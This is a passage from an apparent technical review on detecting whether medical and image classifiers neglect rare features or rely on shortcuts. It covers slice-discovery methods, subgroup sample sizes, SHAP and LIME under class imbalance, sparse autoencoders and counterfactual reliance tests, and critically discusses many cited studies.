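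The last option is to have an algorithm group similar cases, then check whether the model does badly on any group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped cases by the network's activity just before its output. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in a high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error group, so the grouping would have helped a radiologist notice the drains. It did not help with the limb X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

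### How Domino finds slices

A slice is a subset of test cases that share a property. Domino, a widely used method for finding slices on which a model does badly, comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It needs a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases that the classifier has not seen, and it works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. For photographs this is CLIP, a vision-language model that gives a picture and a matching phrase similar embeddings. For chest X-rays, the researchers used models that had learned from X-rays and their reports.
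2. **Slice.** A clustering program looks for groups of cases with similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. A group might consist of similar-looking X-rays that show a disease and that the classifier called healthy.
3. **Describe.** For each slice, Domino averages the embeddings and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding matches the difference best.

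The second step chooses the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

where i runs over the cases and j over the slices, z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the prediction. The setting γ controls a trade-off. A low value produces slices that look alike, and a high value produces slices with the same kind of error.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a data set, a model and a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For rare subtypes in photographs, the first phrase it chose to describe a slice was correct 35% of the time. Because Domino missed almost two thirds of the weak slices, a search that finds none is weak evidence that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false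 sense of security.

### Missed and invented slices

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of mistake in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They generated pictures of simple shapes and gave certain combinations wrong labels in training, so that each network failed on nearly all pictures with those combinations and almost nowhere else. Domino found 64% of these blind spots, and 7% of the slices it returned matched none of them. On real photographs, it found only 38%, even with a more lenient standard for a match. Their own method, PlaneSpot, found 88% of the blind spots in the generated pictures and 48% in the photographs.

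The 7% is probably too low for real use, because it leaves out the tests in which Domino found no blind spot. Nobody can calculate the figure for real photographs, since the networks may have other weaknesses that the researchers don't know about. The networks also got almost every image in the generated blind spots wrong, and a subtype that a model gets right half the time is probably harder to find. On photographs, every method was worse at finding narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras.

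Even when a method finds a real weakness, most of the slice it returns may be unrelated. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on the waterbird pictures. On average, 53% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to the known weak group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Someone who looked only at the top few images would greatly overestimate how well the slice matches the weak group. The researchers' own method did far better, but it needs a special type of network and labels for many visual concepts. For the waterbirds, those labels included the background, which is the shortcut.

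### Slices in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the true labels from Domino's clustering step so that hospitals could use the method before knowing the right diagnoses. They divided chest X-rays into 15 groups and tested a network that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was around 90% in most groups but under 60% in some. Dividing the patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak.

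On photographs of skin lesions, the same method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the network was only 5% accurate. An accuracy this low means that the network wrongly called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The clustering may have caused part of this low accuracy, because it groups cases partly by the network's prediction. When cancers are this scarce, any group that the network mostly calls malignant will have a low accuracy. The group shows where false alarms are concentrated, but it provides little evidence about missed cancers.

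*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that produces groups that are easier to interpret. Its networks estimate named attributes from each image, such as the patient's age bracket or the image quality. CAPRA corrects these estimates using a small set of images with known attributes, then compares performance between the estimated groups. For eye images, knowing the attributes for only 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit. The groups matched the true attribute on 83% of eye images, compared with 38% for groups based on image similarity alone. The table gives the performance gap between groups, in percentage points, for different ways of forming them.

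| How the groups were formed | Eye images | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| CAPRA's estimates | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| Image similarity alone | 38.6 | 51.0 | 81.3 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. A large gap between discovered groups may reflect a real weakness that the recorded attributes miss, or the method may have grouped the errors together. CAPRA can find weaknesses only along attributes that somebody has named, a limit it shares with labelling by experts. Li and colleagues concede that CAPRA needs testing at more hospitals.

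*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays by how much of the signal lies in coarse shapes and how much in fine detail, rather than by what the images show. This balance depends on factors such as the scanner and how a hospital processes its images. For fluid around the lungs in one American collection, the worst group had an AUROC of 0.645. Dividing the same patients by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

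That worst group, though, is probably the outliers (all the images in clusters of fewer than ten) rather than a coherent slice, because its AUROC matches the one reported for them. For two findings in a Spanish collection, the outliers scored better than average. Halimi and colleagues could not easily explain the differences by anything visible in the images or by the patients' demographics, so a hospital would find it hard to act on them.

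The researchers also ran a control that slice searches need, dividing the X-rays at random into groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and diseased patients as the spectral groups. AUROC varied more between the spectral groups than between the random ones, but at most about twice as much. Image profiles therefore carry some information about where the network fails, but a large part of the variation would be expected by chance.

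### How many rare cases a test needs

If a model misses none of n patients with a subtype, its true miss rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/n (the rule of three). With no misses among 30 patients, the upper bound is about 10%. The table gives the number of patients needed for stricter bounds.

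| To show a miss rate of at most | Patients needed with no misses | Patients needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

In the 10,000-patient example, 50 patients have both disease B and the clue. A hospital that tests its model on consecutive patients would need about 11,800 to get 59 such cases, or about 18,600 if the model missed one case. Searching the archives for patients with the clue takes much less work. This gives a usable estimate of sensitivity if the archived patients resemble future ones, but the hospital must estimate positive predictive value from a sample with the normal mix of patients.

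Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, advise developers to decide before collecting data how wide a confidence interval they can accept, and to make each subset large enough on its own. Estimating a sensitivity of 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 patients. They report that pathology test sets typically come from hundreds of patients, so a subtype found in 1% of patients would have only a handful. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends always reporting sensitivity and specificity for subgroups with their confidence intervals, which would at least reveal this shortage.

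### Searching many slices

The more slices an auditor checks, the more of them look bad by chance. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 95% for every kind of patient, and an auditor checks 100 separate slices with 30 diseased patients each. About six of the slices will have four or more missed cases, and so a measured sensitivity of 87% or less.

The usual correction is to divide the significance level by the number of slices, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.05%. A slice then counts as weak only if the model misses at least eight of its 30 cases. If the true sensitivity is 80%, that will happen only 24% of the time. An auditor who had chosen this one slice beforehand would need only five misses, and would detect the weakness 74% of the time. This is a good reason to let doctors list the most dangerous subtypes before anyone searches for weak slices.

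Methods that look for errors can exaggerate a weakness by selecting the failures. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make it look as if the model always fails on such pictures. To avoid this, an auditor can search for slices in one half of the data, describe each in words, and then measure the model on all cases in the other half that fit the description. However, splitting the data leaves only half of the rare cases for each step. Plumb and colleagues propose a similar check with new images.

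### A weak slice and its cause

A confirmed low score shows which patients a model fails on, but not which feature of their images or records caused the errors. The best remedy can depend on the cause. Collecting more images of pneumothoraces without a chest drain could help whatever the cause, but training the model to ignore drains would help only if it relies on them.

Landbirds over water are a known weak group, but the background alone does not explain the errors, since the networks that Konforti and colleagues trained classified about 80% of these pictures correctly. In one subset of the errors, the network had also wrongly judged the bird to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The researchers could trace this because their networks first estimate properties such as size and background, then choose the class from those estimates alone.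 They could therefore change one estimate and see how the answer changed, which is not possible in an ordinary image network because it has no such separate estimates.

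## Can explanation methods show that a rare feature is ignored?

Explanation methods try to estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output, which scores on slices can't show. Analysts most often use them to rank features by overall importance. This ranking is a poor way to find out whether a model ignores a rare feature, because a rare feature ranks low even if the model uses it correctly.

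### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single prediction among the features of the case. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines the method as starting from the model's average output and revealing the case's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output. Analysts estimate the average output from a reference sample called the background data.

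LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies that resemble the original count more. The simple model's weights are the explanation. For tables of patient data, the usual LIME program draws each feature's value according to its frequency in the training data. If a patient has a feature with 1% prevalence, only about 50 of 5,000 copies keep it, so LIME has few examples for estimating that feature's weight.

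### Why global rankings bury rare features

To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over all cases. Take a linear model with independent features, one of which is either present or absent and has weight β and prevalence p. Its SHAP value is β(1 − p) in cases that have the feature and −βp in the others. For positive β, the average size is therefore

mean absolute SHAP value = p × β(1 − p) + (1 − p) × βp = 2βp(1 − p)

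| | Rare feature (β = 3, p = 1%) | Common feature (β = 0.5, p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value where present | 2.97 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value where absent | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In a logistic regression, the rare feature multiplies the odds by 20 and the common one by 1.6, yet the common feature's score is four times as high. For the two scores to be equal, the rare feature would need a weight of about 12.6, which would multiply the odds by about 300,000.

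The ranking correctly measures how much a feature moves predictions across the whole population, but it can't show whether the model neglects the rare feature. If a model gave that feature a third of the weight it should, the feature's score would fall from 0.06 to 0.02, and it would be near the bottom of the list either way.

Explanation methods can show that a model neglects a rare feature if attributions are averaged over only the cases that have it. In the 10,000-patient example, 60 patients have the clue, and its correct weight is 6.9. With that weight, the clue's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.08 over all patients but almost 6.9 among those 60. A model whose average among the 60 is 1 gives the clue far too little weight. The analyst has to select these patients deliberately, because a random sample of 100 patients has a 55% chance of including none of them.

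Plotting every case as a separate dot instead of averaging also helps. Among 1,000 people, the rare feature in the table would appear as 10 dots far from zero and 990 close to it. Lundberg and colleagues combined individual explanations for 14,407 Americans and found risk factors for death that were uncommon but had large effects.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

SHAP can also make an ignored feature look important. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, every patient with the skin sign also had an abnormal blood result. Suppose a model uses only the blood result, and an analyst explains its prediction for a patient with both. If the skin sign is revealed first, it gets all the credit, because everyone with the sign has an abnormal blood result and the expected output therefore rises to its final value at once. If the blood result is revealed first, it gets all the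 credit. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the blood result and the unused skin sign each get half.

This happens because the definition lets one feature carry information about another. Some versions of SHAP, including an option in the program by Lundberg and colleagues, treat the features as independent, so the unused sign gets a value of zero. The model then has to process combinations that never occur in the data, such as the skin sign with a normal blood result, but these combinations help show whether it ignores the sign.

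### Explanations under class imbalance

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, tested how balancing the training data changes explanations. They used British general-practice records of about 1.4 million patients, of whom 8,412 (0.6%) had lung cancer. From these records they drew eight training sets of 13,460 patients, in which the share of cancer patients ranged from 50% down to the original 0.6%. On each set they trained XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), a random forest and a simple neural network. They then explained the predictions for the same 100 test patients and compared each model's ten most important features with those of the model trained on balanced data.

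Rai and colleagues' stricter measure, rank agreement, is the number of features that hold the same position in both lists divided by the number of different features in the two lists. They report that it fell as cancer became rarer in training. At the original prevalence it was below 10% for all three models, with both LIME and SHAP. For one cancer patient, LIME's weight for age was 0.15 in the XGBoost model trained on balanced data and 0.01 in the one trained at the original prevalence. The SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05 between the same two models.

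Rank agreement may overstate the change. If the top feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up one, the lists contain the same features but the agreement is 0%. The study also has no second balanced model trained on other patients, so it is unclear how much the rankings vary by chance.

A bigger problem is that the training set with the original prevalence contained only 82 cancer patients, compared with 6,730 in the balanced set. A symptom that 5% of cancer patients have would occur in about four cancer patients in the first set and about 337 in the second. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of imbalance with the effect of having few cancer cases. A balanced set of 82 patients with cancer and 82 without would have helped separate the two effects.

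### Faulty explanations or different models?

Rai and colleagues see the changes as a weakness of the explanation methods. But they compared explanations of different models, and explanations should differ if the models do.

Some of the change is due to scale, because the researchers explained predicted probabilities. Suppose two logistic regressions both give a feature a weight of 1. In a model trained on balanced data, the feature raises a typical patient's probability from 50% to 73%. In a model trained on data with the original prevalence, it raises the probability from 0.6% to 1.6%. The second attribution is about 23 times smaller, although the feature has the same weight in both models. Explaining the log odds instead would remove this difference.

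Partial dependence plots are better evidence that the models themselves differed. To make one, the analyst sets a feature to the same value for every patient, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. XGBoost's predicted risk rose with age after balanced training, as the real incidence of lung cancer does, but the curve was erratic after training at the original prevalence. The neural network gave current heavy smokers the highest risk after balanced training, but former heavy smokers the highest risk after imbalanced training. The random forest's plots had similar shapes after both. XGBoost and the neural network probably learned less about age and smoking when the training data had so few cancers, and a good explanation should reflect that.

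Rai and colleagues recommend using a balanced model as the reference for judging explanations. This seems doubtful, because the balanced model isn't ground truth either. They concede that balancing inflated the predicted risks, and the average risk in XGBoost's plot peaked at close to 60%. A hospital also needs to know what drives the model it uses.

Partial dependence plots suit rare features better than a SHAP ranking does, because they calculate predictions as if every patient had the feature, so its prevalence does not affect the result. However, Rai and colleagues plotted only age and smoking, so their published plots do not show whether the models neglected coughing up blood, an uncommon but important warning sign of lung cancer that was also in their data.

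### Changing the background data

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, used a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. They computed SHAP values with background data that had a death rate of either 8.8% or 50%, and varied the death rate among the patients to be explained in the same way. Because they kept the model fixed, any change in their results came from the explanation.

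With the original background data, Liu and colleagues marked 14 dots that didn't fit the general trend, such as an age value that moved the prediction in the unexpected direction. Eleven disappeared when they balanced the background. Two more disappeared when they balanced the patients to be explained. They describe these two as corrected, but the new sample had probably just left those patients out, because a patient's SHAP values don't depend on which other patients are in the plot. The last dot belonged to a patient with an extremely high chloride level and seems to have been a real exception.

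Removing such dots makes a plot easier to read, but a rare, decisive finding could also look like an exception to the trend. Another of their tests gives better support for balancing. Networks that used only the top-ranked variables generally predicted deaths better when the ranking came from balanced data.

The formula for linear models shows how balancing can help. In the 10,000-patient example, giving both diseases equal shares raises the clue's prevalence from 0.6% to 25%. If the analyst balances both the background and the patients to be explained, the clue's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.08 to 2.6 with the same model. Balancing helps here because the clue is more common in the rare class. It would not raise the value for a rare feature that is equally common in both classes, because that feature would stay rare.

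Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024) used 7,601 Finnish diabetes records in *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance*. They changed the training and background data together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The most important feature was fairly stable, but the order of the others varied with the amount of data. They conclude that larger background samples give more stable values, but the variances they list for one feature, heart disease, are highest for the largest sample, unless they printed the list in reverse order.

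### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An analyst can compute attributions among the examples that carry a feature only if someone has thought of that feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the network's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

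They tried heatmaps, which mark the influential parts of an image, as well as scores for named concepts and lists of influential training images. The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the test image contained it, but they often did so even for networks that did not rely on it. A network may therefore not use a feature that its heatmap highlights. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

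The explanations did not clearly reveal a shortcut on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected feature. The same rule applies to SHAP values. Neglect is even harder to notice than a shortcut, because a heatmap doesn't mark a sign the network ignores, and a reader must already know where the sign is to notice that it is unmarked.

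They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
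| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median from 4 to 3 for the shortcut model but not for the sound one. So the explanations made people somewhat more cautious, a milder conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

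Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts even if people can't see it. Using two collections of simple computer-generated images, they trained 100 networks that relied on each shortcut and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With heatmaps from one of the collections, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time. It succeeded even with images from other classes that did not contain the shortcut.

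In the other collection, accuracy with heatmaps was between 72% and 83%. Both results are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the heatmaps do contain the information. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same known shortcut. A hospital with one model and an unsuspected shortcut has no such networks to learn from, so the reply doesn't overturn the practical conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues.

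### Probes and principal components

Researchers can search a network's internal activity for the feature instead of explaining its outputs. If they know which cases have the feature, they can train a probe to detect it. Accuracy is as misleading for a rare feature as it is for a rare class, so the probe can easily look better than it is. Balancing the cases removes that problem but leaves few of them. With 60 cases that have the feature and 60 that don't, a linear probe can generally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, if the layer has at least 119 neurons. Only the probe's accuracy on new cases with the feature is evidence that the network represents it.

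Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the directions in which a network's activity varies most, and researchers often look only at the first few. A feature's contribution to that variation scales with p(1 − p), where p is the feature's prevalence, and so does its mean absolute SHAP value. If two features shift the activity equally far, one with 50% prevalence contributes about 25 times as much variance as one with 1% prevalence.

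Lampinen and colleagues found that rarer features explain less of the variance. They also plotted the first two components of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature perfectly. The points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. A researcher who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

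Comparing networks by the similarity of their internal activity has the same weakness. In the follow-up paper, Lampinen and colleagues show that the activity of a network trained on both features was very similar to that of networks trained only on the easy one and very different from that of networks trained only on the hard one. Similar internal activity in two hospital models is therefore little evidence that they use the same rare signs.

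A layer with m neurons also has at most m principal components. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the layer may represent more than m features along overlapping directions. There are then too few principal components for every feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a much larger set of directions, called a dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the network's activity for each input by adding up only a few of these directions. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature, such as a mention of a particular symptom.

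But the autoencoder is also a trained model, and it learns rare features slowly for the same reason other networks do. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with ordinary gradient descent, the error in an isolated feature's direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the share of inputs in which the feature is active. If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. The Adam optimizer narrows the gap, but in a simplified analysis the slowest direction still takes at least 128 times as long.

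Their remedy rescales each update to cancel the effect of frequency. The proof assumes that how active each feature is and how often it occurs are already known. They tested the full method on artificial data with 16,384 known features, and it detected the rarest quarter of them better than any of the other autoencoders. However, they did not include the same method without rescaling in that comparison. The method also differs from the other autoencoders in how it infers which features are active, so the rescaling may not explain all of the improvement.

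Single directions from the new method's largest dictionary identified concepts in the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard method. The test covered 113 classification tasks and did not measure accuracy on rare concepts separately. The new method also needs more computation per input.

The amount of training text also matters. Vafaii and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 50 million tokens, while Google had used 8 billion for its larger ones. A feature that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 50 times in the smaller sample and 8,000 times in the larger. In general text, a medical sign could easily be rarer than once per million tokens.

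If a dictionary has no direction for a rare sign, the network may not represent the sign, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. An analyst can investigate without a dictionary by comparing the network's average activity on cases with and without the sign. A clear difference on new cases would show that the network responds to the sign, but the analyst would have to change the sign or that activity to find out whether the network's answer depends on the sign.

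## How can one test directly whether a model uses a rare feature?

A team with a few domain experts can measure a model's reliance on a rare feature in five steps:

1. Ask the experts which features should matter, in which direction and roughly how much, before they see any of the model's outputs.
2. Build counterfactual pairs by adding each feature to cases that lack it and removing it from cases that have it.
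3. Sort the cases into a two-by-two table, with the rare clue present or absent and the competing frequent pattern present or absent.
4. Compare the shift in the model's odds with the shift that Bayes' rule warrants.
5. Retrain the model with the feature at several prevalences, and plot reliance against prevalence.

The experts go first because anyone who has seen the model's errors can easily find a feature that seems to explain them. The experts can give the size of a feature's effect as a range, for example that a sign multiplies the odds of a disease by 300 to 3,000, and the team can check the range against counts. A hospital that bought its model usually can't retrain it, but it can still do the first four steps, which need only the model's outputs.

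### The test on the 10,000 patients

Suppose the 10,000-patient example also contains a frequent pattern, a set of ordinary symptoms found in 90% of A patients and 30% of B patients. Within each disease, the pattern is unrelated to the clue. The last two columns of the table show invented outputs from two models.

| Clue | Frequent pattern | A patients | B patients | Correct probability of B | Model that ignores the clue (invented) | Model that uses the clue (invented) |
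|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 8,901 | 15 | 0.17% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Present | Present | 9 | 15 | 62.5% | 0.4% | 55% |
| Absent | Absent | 989 | 35 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 35 | 97% | 8.5% | 96% |

The most informative patients have both the clue, which points to B, and the pattern, which points to A. Suppose the hospital orders a further test for everyone whose predicted probability of B is above 3%. Both models select all 1,060 patients without the pattern. Their selections differ only for the 24 patients with both the clue and the pattern, 15 of whom have B. A random test set of 1,000 patients would contain two or three such patients, so the team has to find more in the archives or create them by editing records.

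The size of the response is easiest to judge in log odds. The warranted shift is

log(odds of B with the clue / odds of B without it) = log((50 × 9,890) / (10 × 50)) = log 989 ≈ 6.9

and it is the same with and without the pattern. The first model shifts by 0.3, about 4% of what the clue warrants. The second shifts by 6.4 or 6.5, about 93%. Because only 10 A patients have the clue, the 95% confidence interval for the warranted shift runs from about 6.2 to 7.6, so the second model's shortfall could be due to chance. For the first model, refitting the last layer would help to show whether it had never learned the clue or had outweighed it.

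As with SHAP values, log-odds are a better measure than probabilities, because the same reliance moves a low probability by fewer points. The warranted log-odds shift also doesn't depend on how common B is, so the test set can include as many carriers as the team can find. If the model's shift has a standard deviation of 1.5 across patients, 30 pairs are enough to estimate its mean to within about 0.6.

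The team has to decide which population to use when judging how large a shift is warranted. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a pneumothorax classifier that, on a balanced test set, was overconfident for patients with a chest drain and underconfident for those without. If drains were evidence of pneumothorax among the training patients, some of that extra confidence would have been correct for them. It becomes an error in a population where drains are not evidence of pneumothorax.

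### Reliance at different prevalences

In the last step, the team changes the number of carriers in the training data but keeps the ratio of B to A patients among them at five to one. If that ratio also changed, the plot would mix the effects of rarity and predictivity. The model's shifts in this table are invented too.

| Carriers in training | Warranted shift | Model's shift (invented) | Share of warranted shift |
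|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 12 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 30 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 55% |
| 60 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 93% |

A curve like this would suggest that collecting more carriers helps. If the curve stayed near zero with hundreds of carriers, the more likely causes would be a competing feature or a sign that is hard to detect. Low reliance at six carriers isn't necessarily a fault, because so few carriers provide only weak evidence. The team should also train several models at each prevalence, since results vary with the random starting weights.

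Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, made such a plot for planted features. They added a pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class, such as the digit zero, in data sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the same pattern to test images and measured the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. When the pattern was random noise spread over the whole image, this share rose significantly once one to three training images carried it.

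That response is strong, since raising a probability from 0.01% to 10% takes a shift of about 7 in log odds, as much as the clue justifies in the 10,000-patient example. So rarity alone doesn't make a network ignore a feature. But the noise was very easy to detect, and small patterns in one corner generally had less effect. Penalizing the weights also reduced the effect, as the ridge regression formula would suggest.

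Yang and colleagues found something similar with natural photographs. They removed one setting, such as autumn, from the training data and then put back a few images of it, all showing the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding just ten such images made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

Other experiments plant a feature that is common within one class. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted a microscope lens artefact into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs. They measured reliance on the artefact as balanced accuracy on test images with the artefact in the same share of melanomas, minus balanced accuracy on clean images. This difference rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

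Part of this rise occurs because the artefact can help classify nine times as many melanoma images at 90% prevalence as at 10%. Melanoma is one of nine classes in the average, so the gain per marked melanoma image was roughly 18 percentage points at the lowest prevalence and 70 at the highest. By that measure, reliance rose about fourfold rather than 35-fold. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because every pair contains the feature exactly once.

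*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to a share of the training images of dogs. As that share grew, networks made more mistakes on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The second result is more relevant to neglected features, because the dogs themselves had not changed. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varies both the prevalence of a planted square and whether its position is fixed or random. A similar design could help separate the effect of a feature's frequency from that of its availability.

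### Real cases in which the clues conflict

A team can also look for real cases in which the rare clue and the frequent pattern point to different answers. These cases look natural, but they come from different patients, so other differences between the patients can affect the comparison.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, selected chest X-rays so that the patient's sex correctly predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs (effusion) in 95% of the training images. The trained network's AUROC was 0.79 both on the original test set and on one where sex and effusion were unrelated. On a test set that reversed the training association, its AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The network had relied heavily on sex, but this was obvious only when most test images conflicted with the training association.

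*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) provides, for 100 classes, photographs that show a frequent cue without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. In one photograph, a bee is at the feeder, but the feeder still influences the classifier's answer more than the bee does. The medical equivalent would be an archive of patients who have the decisive sign of one disease along with the typical features of a more common one.

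With text, a program can find the conflicting cases. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). They selected sentence pairs that contain a word like "never" but are not contradictions, and checked whether the model still answered "contradiction" unusually often.

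This could have other causes, so a language model then rewrote the sentences without the word. A program confirmed the word was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences hadn't changed. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as used only if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated answer. Nine of the ten features met this criterion for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models trained on the same data. So a feature's association with the label isn't enough to show that a particular model uses it.

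### Changing what the network encodes

Some attributes, such as age, are hard to edit in an image because they affect all of it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead changed how strongly a network encodes age. They added a second output, which estimates the patient's age, to a network that detects effusion. Amplifying the gradient from this output made the shared layers carry more information about age, and reversing it made them carry less.

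They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random starts each. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple model could estimate age from the shared layers and how much the error rates for the disease varied with age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, less information about age should go with more even error rates, so the error in estimated age should correlate negatively with the unevenness of the error rates.

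| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, age gap enlarged | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, ages matched | Close to zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne, in a skin disease model | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.075) |

The effusion results are as expected, since the correlation grew when the researchers enlarged the age gap and disappeared when they matched the ages. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main reason for the acne model's uneven performance. But the acne model's correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut, and chance could easily explain the difference, so the acne result seems inconclusive.

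They also compared effusion networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on matched data, and by 47% after training on the data with the enlarged gap. Here, too, how well a network encodes age is a poor indication of how much it uses age.

Shortcut testing would be difficult for a rare clue because it needs many trained networks, and both measurements would be noisy when few examples contain the clue. Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups can make the result misleading. The correlation also shows only whether an effect is present, not how large it is, so it can't replace the comparison with Bayes' rule.

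### Editing X-rays with generative models

Generative models can now edit an X-ray while keeping most of the patient's anatomy. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used one to test whether classifiers use the direction of the X-ray beam as a shortcut. Sicker patients are more often X-rayed lying down, with the beam passing from front to back. The researchers trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between beam direction and effusion, then redrew test images as if the beam had come from the other side.

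Redrawing the images changed 11% of the predictions when the training data had no such link and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so this standard metric was a poor indicator of the difference. The 11% is a useful baseline because the editing itself probably caused some of those changes. In a separate check, another classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the redrawn images.

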